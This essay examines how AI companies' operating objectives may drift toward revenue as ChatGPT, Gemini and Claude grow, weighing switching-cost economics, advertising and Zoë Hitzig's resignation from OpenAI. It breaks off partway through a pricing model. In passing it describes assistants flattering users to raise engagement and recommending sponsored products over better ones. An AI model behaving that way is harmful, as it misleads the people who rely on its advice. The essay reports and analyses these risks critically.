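# How a company's goals can drift once a product reaches a large user base, and what that means for trust in AI products

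## What goal drift is, and how AI companies earn their money

Goal drift is a lasting change in what a company in fact optimises for, whether or not its stated goals change. The usual worry is about companies that treat people well while winning them over, and less well once those people are numerous and find it hard to leave. AI assistants have recently become products of that size. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each have something like a billion users, who bring them questions about their health, their money and their marriages. Whether those people can rely on the answers depends partly on how good the models are and partly on what the companies behind them are trying to achieve. (Technical researchers also use "goal drift" for an AI agent that wanders off its assigned task, which is a separate subject.)

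### Stated goals and operating objectives

AI companies tend to have grand stated goals. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which it repeats in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

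Goals this broad are compatible with almost any routine decision a manager might make. Managers instead decide by the operating objective, meaning the measures a company uses to choose what to ship and whom to promote.

An internet provider's telephone helpline shows how goal drift can happen. The company tells customers that the helpline exists to solve their problems, and its managers at first rank staff by how few customers have to ring back within the week. The goal drifts when the company reaches a million customers, the queues grow long, and the managers start ranking staff by calls closed per hour instead. An agent who spends forty minutes tracing a fault would then end the month at the bottom of the list, while one who tells every caller to restart the router would come top and be promoted. Within a year or two, the helpline would be run by people who are good at ending calls, even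 though the mission statement hadn't changed.

Outsiders rarely see a company's operating objective, so they have to infer it from what the company does and from the occasional specific claim. OpenAI made one such claim in January 2026: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is more informative than a mission statement because it names a measure, and someone with access to the company's internal targets could show it to be false. Two months later, while announcing $122 billion in new funding, OpenAI (2026) listed among its successes that people spend four times as long with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app. The two statements can both be true, since a company can measure time spent without trying to increase it, but OpenAI evidently does measure it and considers the total worth advertising.

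### Three things that look like drift

A product sometimes gets worse because the company made a mistake, though users tend to suspect its motives. Rumage (2026), in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*, reports that OpenAI switched off a feature that recommended apps inside ChatGPT because irrelevant pop-ups were spoiling the product for paying subscribers. OpenAI treated the annoyance as a failure. If it had kept the pop-ups because they brought in money, drift would be the better explanation. The definition of drift includes the word "lasting" to exclude mistakes like this one, which the company reversed.

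Making an insincere promise is a different failing from goal drift, because the company's operating objective was the same all along and customers were wrong about it. The broken promise looks much the same from outside in both cases, and telling them apart usually takes memos, targets or testimony from the time when the company made the promise. The distinction matters in practice because picking companies with honest founders would be enough if insincerity were the whole problem, but drift can happen even when founders meant what they promised.

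Some changes serve users even though users dislike them. A company might raise its price to keep the service reliable, or make an assistant less flattering because the flattery led to bad advice. The company's goal stays the same in these cases. Of the changes that resemble goal drift, these are the hardest to judge, because a company can describe nearly anything it does as good for users. For instance, OpenAI argues that ads in its cheapest plans let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. That may well be true, but we don't know what the company will optimise for after some years of depending on advertisers. A useful test is whether the company would reverse a change after learning that it hurt users and raised revenue.

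### Four sources of revenue

AI companies earn money from subscriptions, business contracts, usage-based fees and advertising. These sources overlap, since a business may sign a contract and then pay by use, but each gives a company somewhat different reasons to treat people well or badly.

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee. ChatGPT's plans cost $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), and OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in March 2026. The company makes its money on renewals, so it needs customers to feel each month that the product is worth having, which is a healthy incentive. But every question costs the company money while the fee stays the same, so the most profitable subscriber is one who is glad to have the product but seldom uses it. The company therefore has a reason to cap heavy use. Anthropic warns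 investors that it has changed its usage limits in the past, may do so again, and could damage its reputation by doing so, according to 华尔街见闻's article on its share filing, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "Having read the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users").

The person who signs a business contract for an AI assistant is usually not the person who uses it. The seller has to satisfy purchasing departments and security officers, who want to know whether the tool protects their data and saves them money. Unlike most consumers, businesses have the staff to test such claims. But an employer may want different things from an assistant than its employees do, and the employer decides whether to renew. Business customers supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026, and the company expected them to bring in as much revenue as consumers by the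 end of the year. Anthropic depends on business customers even more. It has 11,900 customers spending over $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), up from about 950 a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻.

With usage-based fees, customers pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text, often a little shorter than a word. Software developers who build their own products on top of a model generally pay this way, as do companies that use AI agents for long jobs such as writing and testing code. Usage-based fees brought Anthropic $13.06 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue, and subscriptions of all kinds brought in the rest. A few people account for much of the spending. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, users who did not use its coding agent averaged under $75 a month, while the top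 5% of those who did use it spent roughly twenty times as much.

A company that charges by usage gains when customers get more work done, but also when its model uses more tokens than a task needs. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that more tokens per task mean higher costs for the customer, and that the money goes to Anthropic. Customers see the bill, which limits this incentive. Anthropic evidently thinks they care about the cost, because it tells investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

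Advertising differs from the rest because the user pays nothing and advertisers pay to reach the user. The company gains from having more users, holding their attention for longer and knowing what they are about to buy. Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, which companies track with figures such as daily active users or time spent. Ad load is how much advertising a user sees per unit of use. A company can raise its advertising revenue by increasing either one, at least until people start to leave.

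The three companies depend on advertising to very different degrees. Within six weeks, OpenAI's first advertising trial was bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year, less than half of one percent of the company's total revenue of $2 billion a month. Google's parent company, Alphabet, relies largely on advertising. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the business line that includes search advertising earned $63.35 billion of the company's $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures are for the parent company and are little direct evidence about Gemini; early in 2026 Google said that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, finds no sign in the filing that the company plans to start.

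### What a free user costs

A newspaper writes an article once, and each extra online reader costs the publisher almost nothing. Even a tiny amount of advertising covers that expense, so free readers are nearly pure gain. An AI model generates each answer afresh, and specialised chips must carry out an enormous calculation for every token, so the ten-thousandth question costs about as much to answer as the first. Free users of an AI assistant therefore add to the company's costs with every question they ask.

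Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in early 2025, Rijo reports. Those totals include computing for both paying and free users. Anthropic records the free users' share under sales and marketing, along with its advertising, as 华尔街见闻 points out. In accounting terms, then, Anthropic is spending that money to win free users as customers. OpenAI offers people on ChatGPT's free plan a way to turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

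This is multiplied by the number of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's notes from the speech in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claimed 1.2 billion by late September 2026, though it referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include products besides ChatGPT. Gemini reached 1 billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Alphabet repeated the figure in October, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports the year's gain as 350 million. The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly figure but will be missing from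 most weekly ones.

Most of these people pay nothing. In March 2026, ChatGPT had about eighteen weekly users for every subscriber. Some of the other seventeen had access through an employer, but the great majority used it for free. Investors, paying customers or advertisers have to cover the cost of serving them.

### Why a decline could go unnoticed

Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. A shopper can judge a chair before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but a patient who takes a doctor's advice and recovers may never learn whether the treatment helped, or whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

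Much of what people ask an AI assistant for is of this kind. Suppose someone asks which water heater to buy, and the assistant recommends the second-best model because its maker has paid for the recommendation. The heater works, so the buyer has no reason to complain. Even a suspicious buyer would find it hard to investigate. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, a critical commentary on ChatGPT's ads, points out that users can't see a model's training data or later adjustments, so they can't audit whether it has come to favour one product over another. Conversations are also private and tailored to the person, so two customers seldom have the same answer to compare.

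This doesn't hold for everything an assistant does. Users can tell when code doesn't run or a recipe turns out badly, and a company that let its standards slip across the board would hear about it from programmers within days. But if only the advice got worse, a large decline might produce few complaints. It might even please people, because sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, makes advice worse in a way that many users enjoy.

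### Three views of what happens next

Much of the disagreement about AI companies concerns lock-in. Users are locked in when switching to a rival would mean losing something valuable, such as an assistant's memory of years of conversations.

One view is that growth itself turns companies against their users. A company offers users value while it needs to attract them, but once they are locked in, it can earn more by taking value from them.

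Others argue that competition and reputation prevent this. Users can easily switch to a rival assistant, and a company whose product is advice stands to lose more than it could gain by betraying their trust.

A third group thinks the outcome depends on who pays the company and who controls it. Two companies of the same size may treat their users differently if one sells advertising and the other subscriptions, or if only one must put its shareholders first.

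## The case that growth turns companies against their users

People who hold this view think that a company with a great many users who find it hard to leave faces temptations that a small company doesn't, and that sooner or later somebody inside gives in to one. They can think this without believing that the founders of AI companies are greedy or lied about their intentions. Several mechanisms could lead somebody to give in, and some would work even if the others turned out to be weak.

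### Doctorow's account of platform decay

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and internet activist, coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse. The American Dialect Society chose it as its 2023 word of the year, and Doctorow has since published a book with that title, according to Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025).

*No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024) describes how platforms decay in stages. A platform first treats its users well. Once they are locked in, it treats them worse to please the business customers that provide its revenue, such as advertisers and sellers. When those businesses can't afford to leave either, the platform takes value from them too and keeps the gains for its shareholders, leaving both groups with barely enough value to make them stay. A shorter version, in Doctorow's *An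 Audacious Plan to Halt the Internet's Enshittification*, ends with the platforms dying. That last stage is the least convincing, since Google, Facebook and Amazon, among his main examples, are still in business.

Doctorow calls the technique that makes this possible "twiddling". A digital platform can change its prices and rankings from moment to moment, and differently for each person. His example is Uber, which offers more money to drivers who turn down a lot of jobs. If a driver then accepts more work, the algorithm lowers the pay in small steps. The driver can't easily tell, having no fixed rate to compare an offer with. A company has at least as much room to do this with an AI assistant, because the assistant writes every answer for one person and no one can check it against a public price list or page of rankings.

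Companies have long wanted to do such things, so Doctorow has to explain why they now do more of them. He thinks four constraints used to hold them back. Competition meant mistreated customers could go elsewhere, until lax antitrust enforcement let rivals merge. Regulators could punish cheating, but an industry of a few rich companies can agree on what to lobby for and has the money to get it. Users could also defend themselves, with ad blockers or cheap third-party printer ink, until companies used intellectual property law to stop them. *How to save the internet from enshittification*, Sala's interview with Doctorow, lists this constraint as "interoperability or self-help", where interoperability is the ability of one company's product to work with another's. Finally, skilled workers could refuse to make a product worse, until mass layoffs took away their bargaining power.

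According to ECGI's *How to stop enshittification before it kills the internet*, Doctorow blames high switching costs and the disappearance of rivals for keeping people on a worse platform, and rejects the explanation that they stay because they still like it.

On his account, the executives always took as much from users as they could, and now they can take more. What the company optimises for changes, because managers no longer need happy users to make money. But the idea of goal drift fits a little awkwardly, since the executives wanted the same thing throughout. His account also implies that users gain little by choosing a company whose leaders seem decent, because much of that decency may have come from the constraints.

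AI assistants don't fit this description neatly. Competition is lively, with several good assistants to choose from, but users' ability to protect themselves looks weaker than it was on the web. An ad blocker could hide a labelled ad below an answer, but it couldn't remove bias from the recommendation itself, because there is no unbiased version to restore.

### Bargains first, worse terms later

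Economists described a similar pattern long before Doctorow, in work on switching costs. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or habit by changing products. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that companies selling identical products may compete hard for customers at first and then charge them as much as a cartel would. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes the choice every company in such a market faces between setting a low price to capture customers and a high price to profit from the ones it has.

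The simplest model has two periods, two identical companies and one customer. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, set it out as follows. Serving the customer costs a company c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing companies costs the customer s. In the second period, the company that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s. Its rival can't sell for less than c₂ without losing money, and a customer who left would have to bear s as well. Both companies foresee this extra profit of s, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first price to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays

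(c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂,

which is exactly what they would have paid if switching were free.

In this model, the low early price fully compensates customers for being overcharged later. If AI assistants worked this way, users would have little to complain about. But the result depends on the company taking its profit by raising the price, and it could lower the quality instead.

Suppose that leaving an assistant would cost a user $6 in lost time, history and habits. The company can then make the service worth up to $6 less to that user without losing them. Say it switches to a cheaper model, which makes the service worth $6 less to the user but saves the company only $2. Competition can't have forced the company to offer more than that $2 as an early discount. Even with the full discount, the user ends up $4 worse off. If the company had instead raised its price by $6, it would have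 gained $6, competition could have forced it to offer all of that as an early discount, and the user would have come out even.

No one receives the missing $4. The users are worse off even if the company earns only an ordinary profit and competition for new users is intense. A critic who looks for high profits as proof of mistreatment could therefore miss the harm.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that companies can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that a contract on price does little to help when quality is hard to specify. Such a contract can even do harm, because a company that would have raised its price has to cut quality to get its profit, which is a more wasteful way to exploit customers. A promise to keep an AI assistant free, or to hold a subscription at $20, likewise fixes the price and leaves quality open.

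The early discount may also be smaller than competition would suggest. Companies sometimes spend their expected profits on marketing, which doesn't benefit customers. A free product can't get any cheaper, although the company can still compete by improving it.

The temptation grows as new users become a smaller share of the total, at least when a company has to treat old and new users alike. Suppose a change would earn an extra $1 a year from each existing user but put off one in ten newcomers, each worth $20. A company with 10 million users, expecting another 10 million, would gain $10 million and lose $20 million, so it would not make the change. A company with a billion users, expecting another 50 million, would gain $1 billion and lose $100 million. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this the "fat-cat" effect, in which companies with many customers charge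 more because they have more to gain from the customers they have than from winning new ones. In one of the models that Farrell and Klemperer survey, prices are also higher when the market is growing more slowly.

A shortage of cash has the same effect, because a company that needs money now will care less about customers it might win later. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of American supermarkets in which the chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. An AI company that relies on investors to cover its losses would be in a similar position if those investors lost patience.

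The evidence for the wider theory is limited. Farrell and Klemperer believe that switching costs usually raise profits, but they knew of no convincing evidence for this outside the laboratory. The fat-cat effect also gives smaller rivals an opening, because a company focused on making more money from its existing customers leaves new ones to its competitors. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* disputes the conventional view that they do, using a model fitted to data on packaged groceries, and Cabral (2012) still treated it as an open question whether switching costs raise or lower prices. Most of this dispute is about prices, however, and the $4 loss in the example doesn't depend on prices going up.

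### The user on the point of leaving

A company can neglect its most devoted users without intending to exploit anyone. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, studied a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The price has to be low enough to keep the least keen customer, so it doesn't show how much the others value quality.

Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which x people will buy a product of quality q, which is the most that the least keen of them will pay. The company's revenue is x × P(x, q). A slight improvement in quality raises revenue by x times the extra amount the least keen customer would pay, while it benefits customers as a whole by x times the extra amount the average customer would pay. When the average customer cares more about quality than the least keen one does, the company will turn down improvements that are worth more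 to its customers than they cost.

Suppose an assistant has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and improving its medical answers would cost $300 a month. Ninety loyal subscribers would each value the improvement at $5 a month. The other ten, who are close to cancelling, would each value it at $1. The improvement is worth $460 a month in total, which is more than it costs, so it ought to happen. But if the company raises the price by $1, it collects only $100 more. If it raises the price by $5, it collects $450 more from the loyal subscribers but loses $200 when the other ten leave, for a gain of $250. Both gains are less than the $300 cost, so the company is better off without the improvement.

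The same logic applies to cuts in quality, and it applies more strongly to a free product, because the company can't charge for improvements. If the company is deciding whether a cheaper model is good enough for its free users, the most profitable choice depends on how many of them would leave. The people who rely on the assistant most have little effect on that choice, because they would put up with a lot before giving it up.

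Spence's result doesn't always count against the company. If the users closest to leaving care most about quality, the company will supply more of it than the average user wants. This may be true of programmers, who constantly compare rival models and can tell when one has become worse. It seems less likely to be true of someone who asks for a birthday poem twice a year. An assistant with a billion users has both kinds, and the company can check which of them are leaving, but outsiders mostly can't.

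### Advertisers as a second customer

Once a company sells advertising, it also has to satisfy advertisers, whose interests partly conflict with those of its users. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) extends Spence's reasoning to such businesses, which bring two groups together and charge them differently.

Weyl's example is a newspaper whose loyal readers have high incomes, dislike the ads and would pay a good deal for the articles. The readers who might cancel at any moment mind the ads less. The newspaper sets the number of ads with the readers it might lose in mind, so it prints more than its loyal readers would like. Weyl presents this as an illustration of the theory and offers no evidence that newspapers behave this way. He also mentions a study arguing that readers don't dislike advertising. In his other example, American Express puts too little effort into signing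 up shops, because its most loyal cardholders care more about being able to use the card than the wavering ones do.

The theory is therefore a reason to expect neglect of loyal users under certain conditions, but it doesn't predict how large the neglect will be. Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment also titled *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, add that Weyl misstated some key formulas. They read his results as explaining a company's incentive to change its prices slightly, and argue that the total distortion could be very different.

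Another, simpler reason to worry about advertisers is that they notice what they are getting. An advertiser can see every week how many sales a campaign produced and will move its budget if the number falls. A user who gets a slightly worse recommendation for a water heater usually doesn't know it. A company that hears regular complaints from advertisers and none from users will tend to fix the advertisers' problems, even if its managers care equally about both groups.

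Growth matters because advertisers pay for reach. An assistant with 100,000 users would earn very little from ads and might lose more than that by annoying people. With hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny amount per user adds up to a business large enough to need its own managers.

### Tests that end too soon

Large internet companies usually decide on changes with A/B tests, in which they show a new version to a small random group of users for a couple of weeks and compare the results with everyone else's. These tests work well for effects that appear quickly, such as the revenue from an extra ad, which shows up the same day. They can miss a user's gradual loss of confidence, which may take a year to appear.

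A change might raise revenue per user by 1% but drive away 2% of users, spread evenly over two years. A two-week test would lose about one user in 2,600, which few people would notice, so the company would adopt the change. After ten changes like this, revenue per user would be up about 10% and the number of users down about 18%. The company would earn roughly 10% less than when it started, even though every test showed a gain.

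Nobody in this story intended to mistreat users, and the company would have been better off knowing about the harm. It could find out by keeping some users on the old version for a year or two and comparing them with the rest. But a longer test only corrects the company's estimate of its own revenue. If people get worse advice without realising it, they won't leave, and the test will show no harm however long it runs.

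A small company makes many product decisions by debating them, partly because it has too few users to measure an effect of 1%. As it grows, it can measure smaller gains, and employees find it harder to object to a change that improves every metric.

### How a means becomes the end

Sociologists noticed more than a century ago that organisations can lose sight of their purpose. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels argued from the example of Europe's socialist parties that even movements devoted to democracy end up controlled by a few leaders, who come to care more about preserving the organisation than about the change it was founded to bring. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change among officials, which he called the displacement of goals. Officials who are trained and promoted for following rules may come to treat following them as the goal, in place of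 whatever the rules were meant to achieve.

Revenue is the obvious candidate to displace an AI company's original goal. OpenAI presents advertising as a way to pay for wider access to ChatGPT, and its leaders may well see it that way. But the people they hire to sell the ads will have revenue targets, and none of them is likely to be promoted for deciding that the free plan has enough advertising. As with the telephone helpline, people who do well on the current measure get promoted and then choose the next one.

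Growth also changes who works at the company. People who join a small research group that might easily fail tend to care about its goals. Ten years later, when the company has thousands of employees, many of them will have joined because it is a good job. Doctorow thinks that committed workers were once a real obstacle to bad decisions. Technology companies appealed to a sense of mission to get them to work long hours, then found that these workers objected when told to spoil a product they had built. Their objections counted because they could easily find another job. Leading AI researchers still can, but the staff who decide where ads go may be easier to replace.

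New investors add to the pressure, since people who buy shares at a high price need the company to grow enough to justify it. An opinion piece from VUB, a university in Brussels, put OpenAI's 2024 loss at $5 billion and reported that the company expected to lose $44 billion in total before making a profit in 2029. In *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, The Decoder argues that a stock market listing, which it then expected within the year, would increase the demand for fast revenue growth. Investors can be patient, and some think that users' trust is what makes the company valuable, but the company now has to satisfy them as well as its founders.

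### Hitzig's resignation over ads in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig's case combines several of these worries. She spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

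Hitzig worries about advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT, though she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself and accepts that AI is expensive to run. Users have confided their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. She calls the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Ads that draw on it could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

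OpenAI has promised to label its ads, place them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Hitzig expects the first ads to follow these rules but doubts that later ones will, because a business that depends on advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which she says gradually weakened its early promises about privacy and user votes under pressure from advertising.

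Hitzig suspects that the erosion has already begun. OpenAI's principles rule out optimising for engagement solely to sell more ads, but she cites reports that the company optimises for daily active users anyway, probably by making the model more flattering. This is the weakest part of the essay, because she relies on other people's reports, offers no internal document, and says only that flattery is the likely method. The reports also wouldn't contradict OpenAI's claim that it doesn't optimise for time spent, since a company could want people to come back every day without caring how long they stay. They would still be a reason for concern, because flattery is one way to bring people back.

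The rest of her argument is a prediction based on incentives, and her having worked at OpenAI gives it only limited support. She does know how people inside the company talked about pricing and safety, and she resigned over the matter. Unobjectionable ads in the first year wouldn't refute her prediction, since she expected those too.

Hitzig proposes three alternatives to showing everyone ads or reserving good AI for the rich. Under the first, businesses that use AI for work they once paid people to do, such as a property website that has AI write its listings, would pay a surcharge. The money would fund free or cheap access for the public. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poor households. That fund works because the law requires every carrier to contribute. An AI company that imposed a surcharge on its own would presumably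 lose business customers to a rival that didn't.

Hitzig's second proposal would allow advertising but put it under a board of independent experts and user representatives. The board would have binding authority over which conversations the company could use to target ads, what counted as an important policy change, and what the company had to tell people. She points to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content bind the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* considers the Oversight Board a poor precedent because, in its view, Meta has routinely ignored the board. The German precedent seems stronger, since the law guarantees workers their seats.

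The remaining proposal is to hand users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. The model Hitzig cites is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may see them. Such an arrangement would protect the archive that worries her most. It would do less to prevent biased recommendations, because an assistant can favour a sponsor using only the user's question.

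Users may not resist much. Gizmodo cites a Forrester survey in which 83% of respondents said they would keep using the free version of ChatGPT if it carried ads. Perhaps they, reasonably, don't mind labelled ads below an answer. But they were answering a question about ads they could see, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would react to the hidden influence that Hitzig fears.

### Chatbots before the pressure for profit

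In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, Rufus Rock (2025) thinks today's AI products could be the best we will ever have, even if the technology keeps improving. AI enthusiasts often say that today's models are the worst we will ever have. The article grows out of Rock's research with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss on how Amazon profits from its customers' attention.

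Rock wanted a candle that smelled of something between a pine forest and an old bookshop. Amazon's search would have been hopeless for this, but ChatGPT suggested five good candidates and Rock bought one. In Rock's account, the experience was pleasant because ChatGPT was not yet under pressure to earn the profits investors expect. A search page full of ads makes money from every extra click, so an assistant that finds the right product in two clicks gives up income that Amazon and Google collect. Rock expects AI companies to want that income eventually, and to show more ads and less relevant products.

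ChatGPT had no ads when the article appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI began testing them less than three months later. This supports Rock's argument only modestly, since labelled ads beneath an answer are different from worse answers. Rock's premise that nobody knew how to make these models profitable is less convincing now, because Anthropic's computing costs have since fallen to about half of its revenue. A company that can support itself through business customers has less need to profit at the public's expense. The argument applies best to companies with an enormous number of free users and no other way to pay for serving them.

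Rock also notices that answers can get worse even if the AI company's goals don't change. ChatGPT could recommend a good candle because people who had tried it discussed it honestly online. Sellers have started filling forums and review sites with machine-written praise, which ChatGPT may then repeat. To users, this would look the same as ChatGPT starting to favour sponsors.

Rock also sees early evidence that a company can make more money by making its product better. Amazon credits its shopping chatbot with $10 billion in additional sales, and estimates that customers who use it are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The second figure may overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who ask a shopping assistant questions are probably already closer to buying. To keep companies focused on improving their products, Rock wants governments to make them publish the internal measures they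 use to run each one, such as monthly active users or time spent. That would let outsiders see much of the operating objective, which they now have to guess.

### What the view predicts, and what would refute it

If growth turns companies against their users, we would expect companies to treat users worse as growth slows and as leaving becomes harder, and companies short of money to start earlier. New users should get better terms than existing ones wherever a company can tell them apart. Advice on health, money and shopping should get worse well before code does, because users notice faults in code at once. We would also expect companies to keep changes that turn out to hurt users and raise revenue.

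AI companies' good behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence against this view. ChatGPT and Gemini have both been gaining users fast, and a company whose product is growing quickly can be expected to treat people well for now, even if it intends to exploit them later.

Supporters of this view can always say that a company will turn against its users later, so the view needs a deadline to be worth testing. A fair one might be several years after an assistant's user numbers level off. Suppose that by then its ad load had hardly risen, outside tests still found no favour to sponsors in its answers, and its free users still got good models, even though the company could plainly have earned more by doing otherwise. Growth would then not have had the effect that the view claims.

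Evidence about lock-in could settle part of the question sooner. If people can move to a rival assistant in an afternoon without losing anything they care about, Doctorow's second stage can't begin and the $6 in the switching-cost example shrinks towards zero. Spence's result and the problem of short tests would still apply, since neither depends on lock-in.

The most telling evidence would come from comparing companies. Suppose two assistants each reach a billion users and stop growing, but only the one that sells advertising starts to work against its users. Size alone could not explain that difference, and a better explanation would have to start with who pays for each assistant.

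## The case that competition and reputation hold companies in line

People who hold this view need only believe that mistreating users costs a company more than it earns, not that AI companies are kind. Many of them also defend advertising. Hitzig saw it as the main danger, but they see it as the way to pay for serving people who would otherwise get a poor service or none.

### Advertising as a way to pay for access

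OpenAI's argument for ads in ChatGPT starts from the cost of free users. Fidji Simo, who runs its consumer products, presented the ads as a way to bring AI to more people. In *Will OpenAI Ads Click with Users?*, Siegler finds this reasonable because paid plans will never reach as many people as a free or cheap product, but he recalls that Sam Altman once called advertising "a last resort". By February 2026, Altman was defending advertising against Anthropic, which had criticised the idea and run commercials during the Super Bowl. According to AIChief's *OpenAI COO*, he replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, and that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than Americans use Claude.

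Altman is right that free access matters, and somebody has to pay for it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI's computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion. The need for money explains why a company would start selling ads, but it gives the company no reason to stop at a harmless amount.

OpenAI's executives cite trust when they discuss advertising. Before the company had any ads, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the product's appeal lay in giving people the best answer with "no other stakeholder in the middle". *If we use AI to make decisions for us* (2025) reports that he thought some kind of advertising might preserve this but called it a novel concept. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said in February 2026 that getting ads right meant keeping users' trust very high, and asked for a few months to show it.

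These statements make commercial sense. Advertisers will pay most to reach people who are asking an assistant what to buy, but those people will stop asking if they suspect that sponsors influence the answers. A company that let sponsors influence its advice would therefore drive away the people advertisers pay to reach.

### Thompson's case that ads improve the product

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks OpenAI should have introduced ads years earlier. In *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*, written shortly before the company announced ads, he argues that advertising would make ChatGPT "a better product". More people would use a well-funded free version, and use it more, which would give OpenAI more feedback to learn from. OpenAI would also learn users' tastes from what they buy after seeing an ad, and its answers would suit them better. He argues that relying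 on subscriptions had left most users with an inferior version.

Thompson also considers the competition formidable. Google's Gemini 3 had just outscored OpenAI's best model on many tests, and Google can use its search profits to outlast a rival that loses money. He points out that users of Google's search engine have always been able to switch to a competitor with one click, and that they stay because they prefer Google. Doctorow would dispute that, but an assistant works equally well whichever one a user's friends choose, so switching doesn't mean losing touch with them, as leaving Facebook does.

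Part of Thompson's argument, however, implies that competition would restrain OpenAI less once its ads had succeeded. He says advertising would "dramatically deepen OpenAI's moat", meaning its protection from competitors, and that a rival would have to change the habits of 800 million people one at a time.

He wasn't satisfied with the ads OpenAI later announced, which Stratechery called an important step but not yet the right ones. According to a summary in Ray Data Co's *stratechery ads in chatgpt* (2026), he objects that ads matched to the current conversation may appear to influence the answer. He would prefer ads like Instagram's, which are based on what the company knows about a person, not on the question being asked. That would make the answers look more independent, but it would rely more heavily on the record of what users have confided, which is what worries Hitzig.

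Mobile Dev Memo, a publication about digital advertising, makes the narrower claim that advertising is the best way for a company to maximise revenue if its product can reach billions of people. A critic could fully accept this claim, but users need to know whether they also benefit when a company relies on advertising.

### Who gains when ads fund the service

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) study that question with a mathematical model in *Monetizing Intelligence*. In the model, a single company offers several plans, each with a quality *q*, an ad level *α* between 0 and 1, and a price. People differ in how much they care about quality, which the model represents by a number *θ* spread evenly between 0 and 1.

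Two assumptions do most of the work. The first is that ads make an assistant less useful, because a sponsor bends its recommendations, or because users trust it less and tell it less. An answer of quality *q* is then worth only *q*(1 − *δα*) to the user, where *δ* is the share of usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. The second is that better answers make ads more valuable, since a model that understands what someone wants can match an ad to it. The company earns

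*λqα* + *r*(*α* − *α*²/2)

from each person's ads, where *λ* measures how much quality adds to advertising revenue and *r* covers the revenue that doesn't depend on quality. Providing quality *q* costs *q*²/2.

Without ads, the company gives people quality 2*θ* − 1 if *θ* is above one half, and nothing otherwise. It could profitably serve some of the others, but a decent cheap plan would tempt its best-paying subscribers to downgrade. With a full load of ads, the quality becomes

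(2*θ* − 1)(1 − *δ*) + *λ*

wherever that is above zero. The added *λ* makes it worth serving some people who would otherwise have got nothing.

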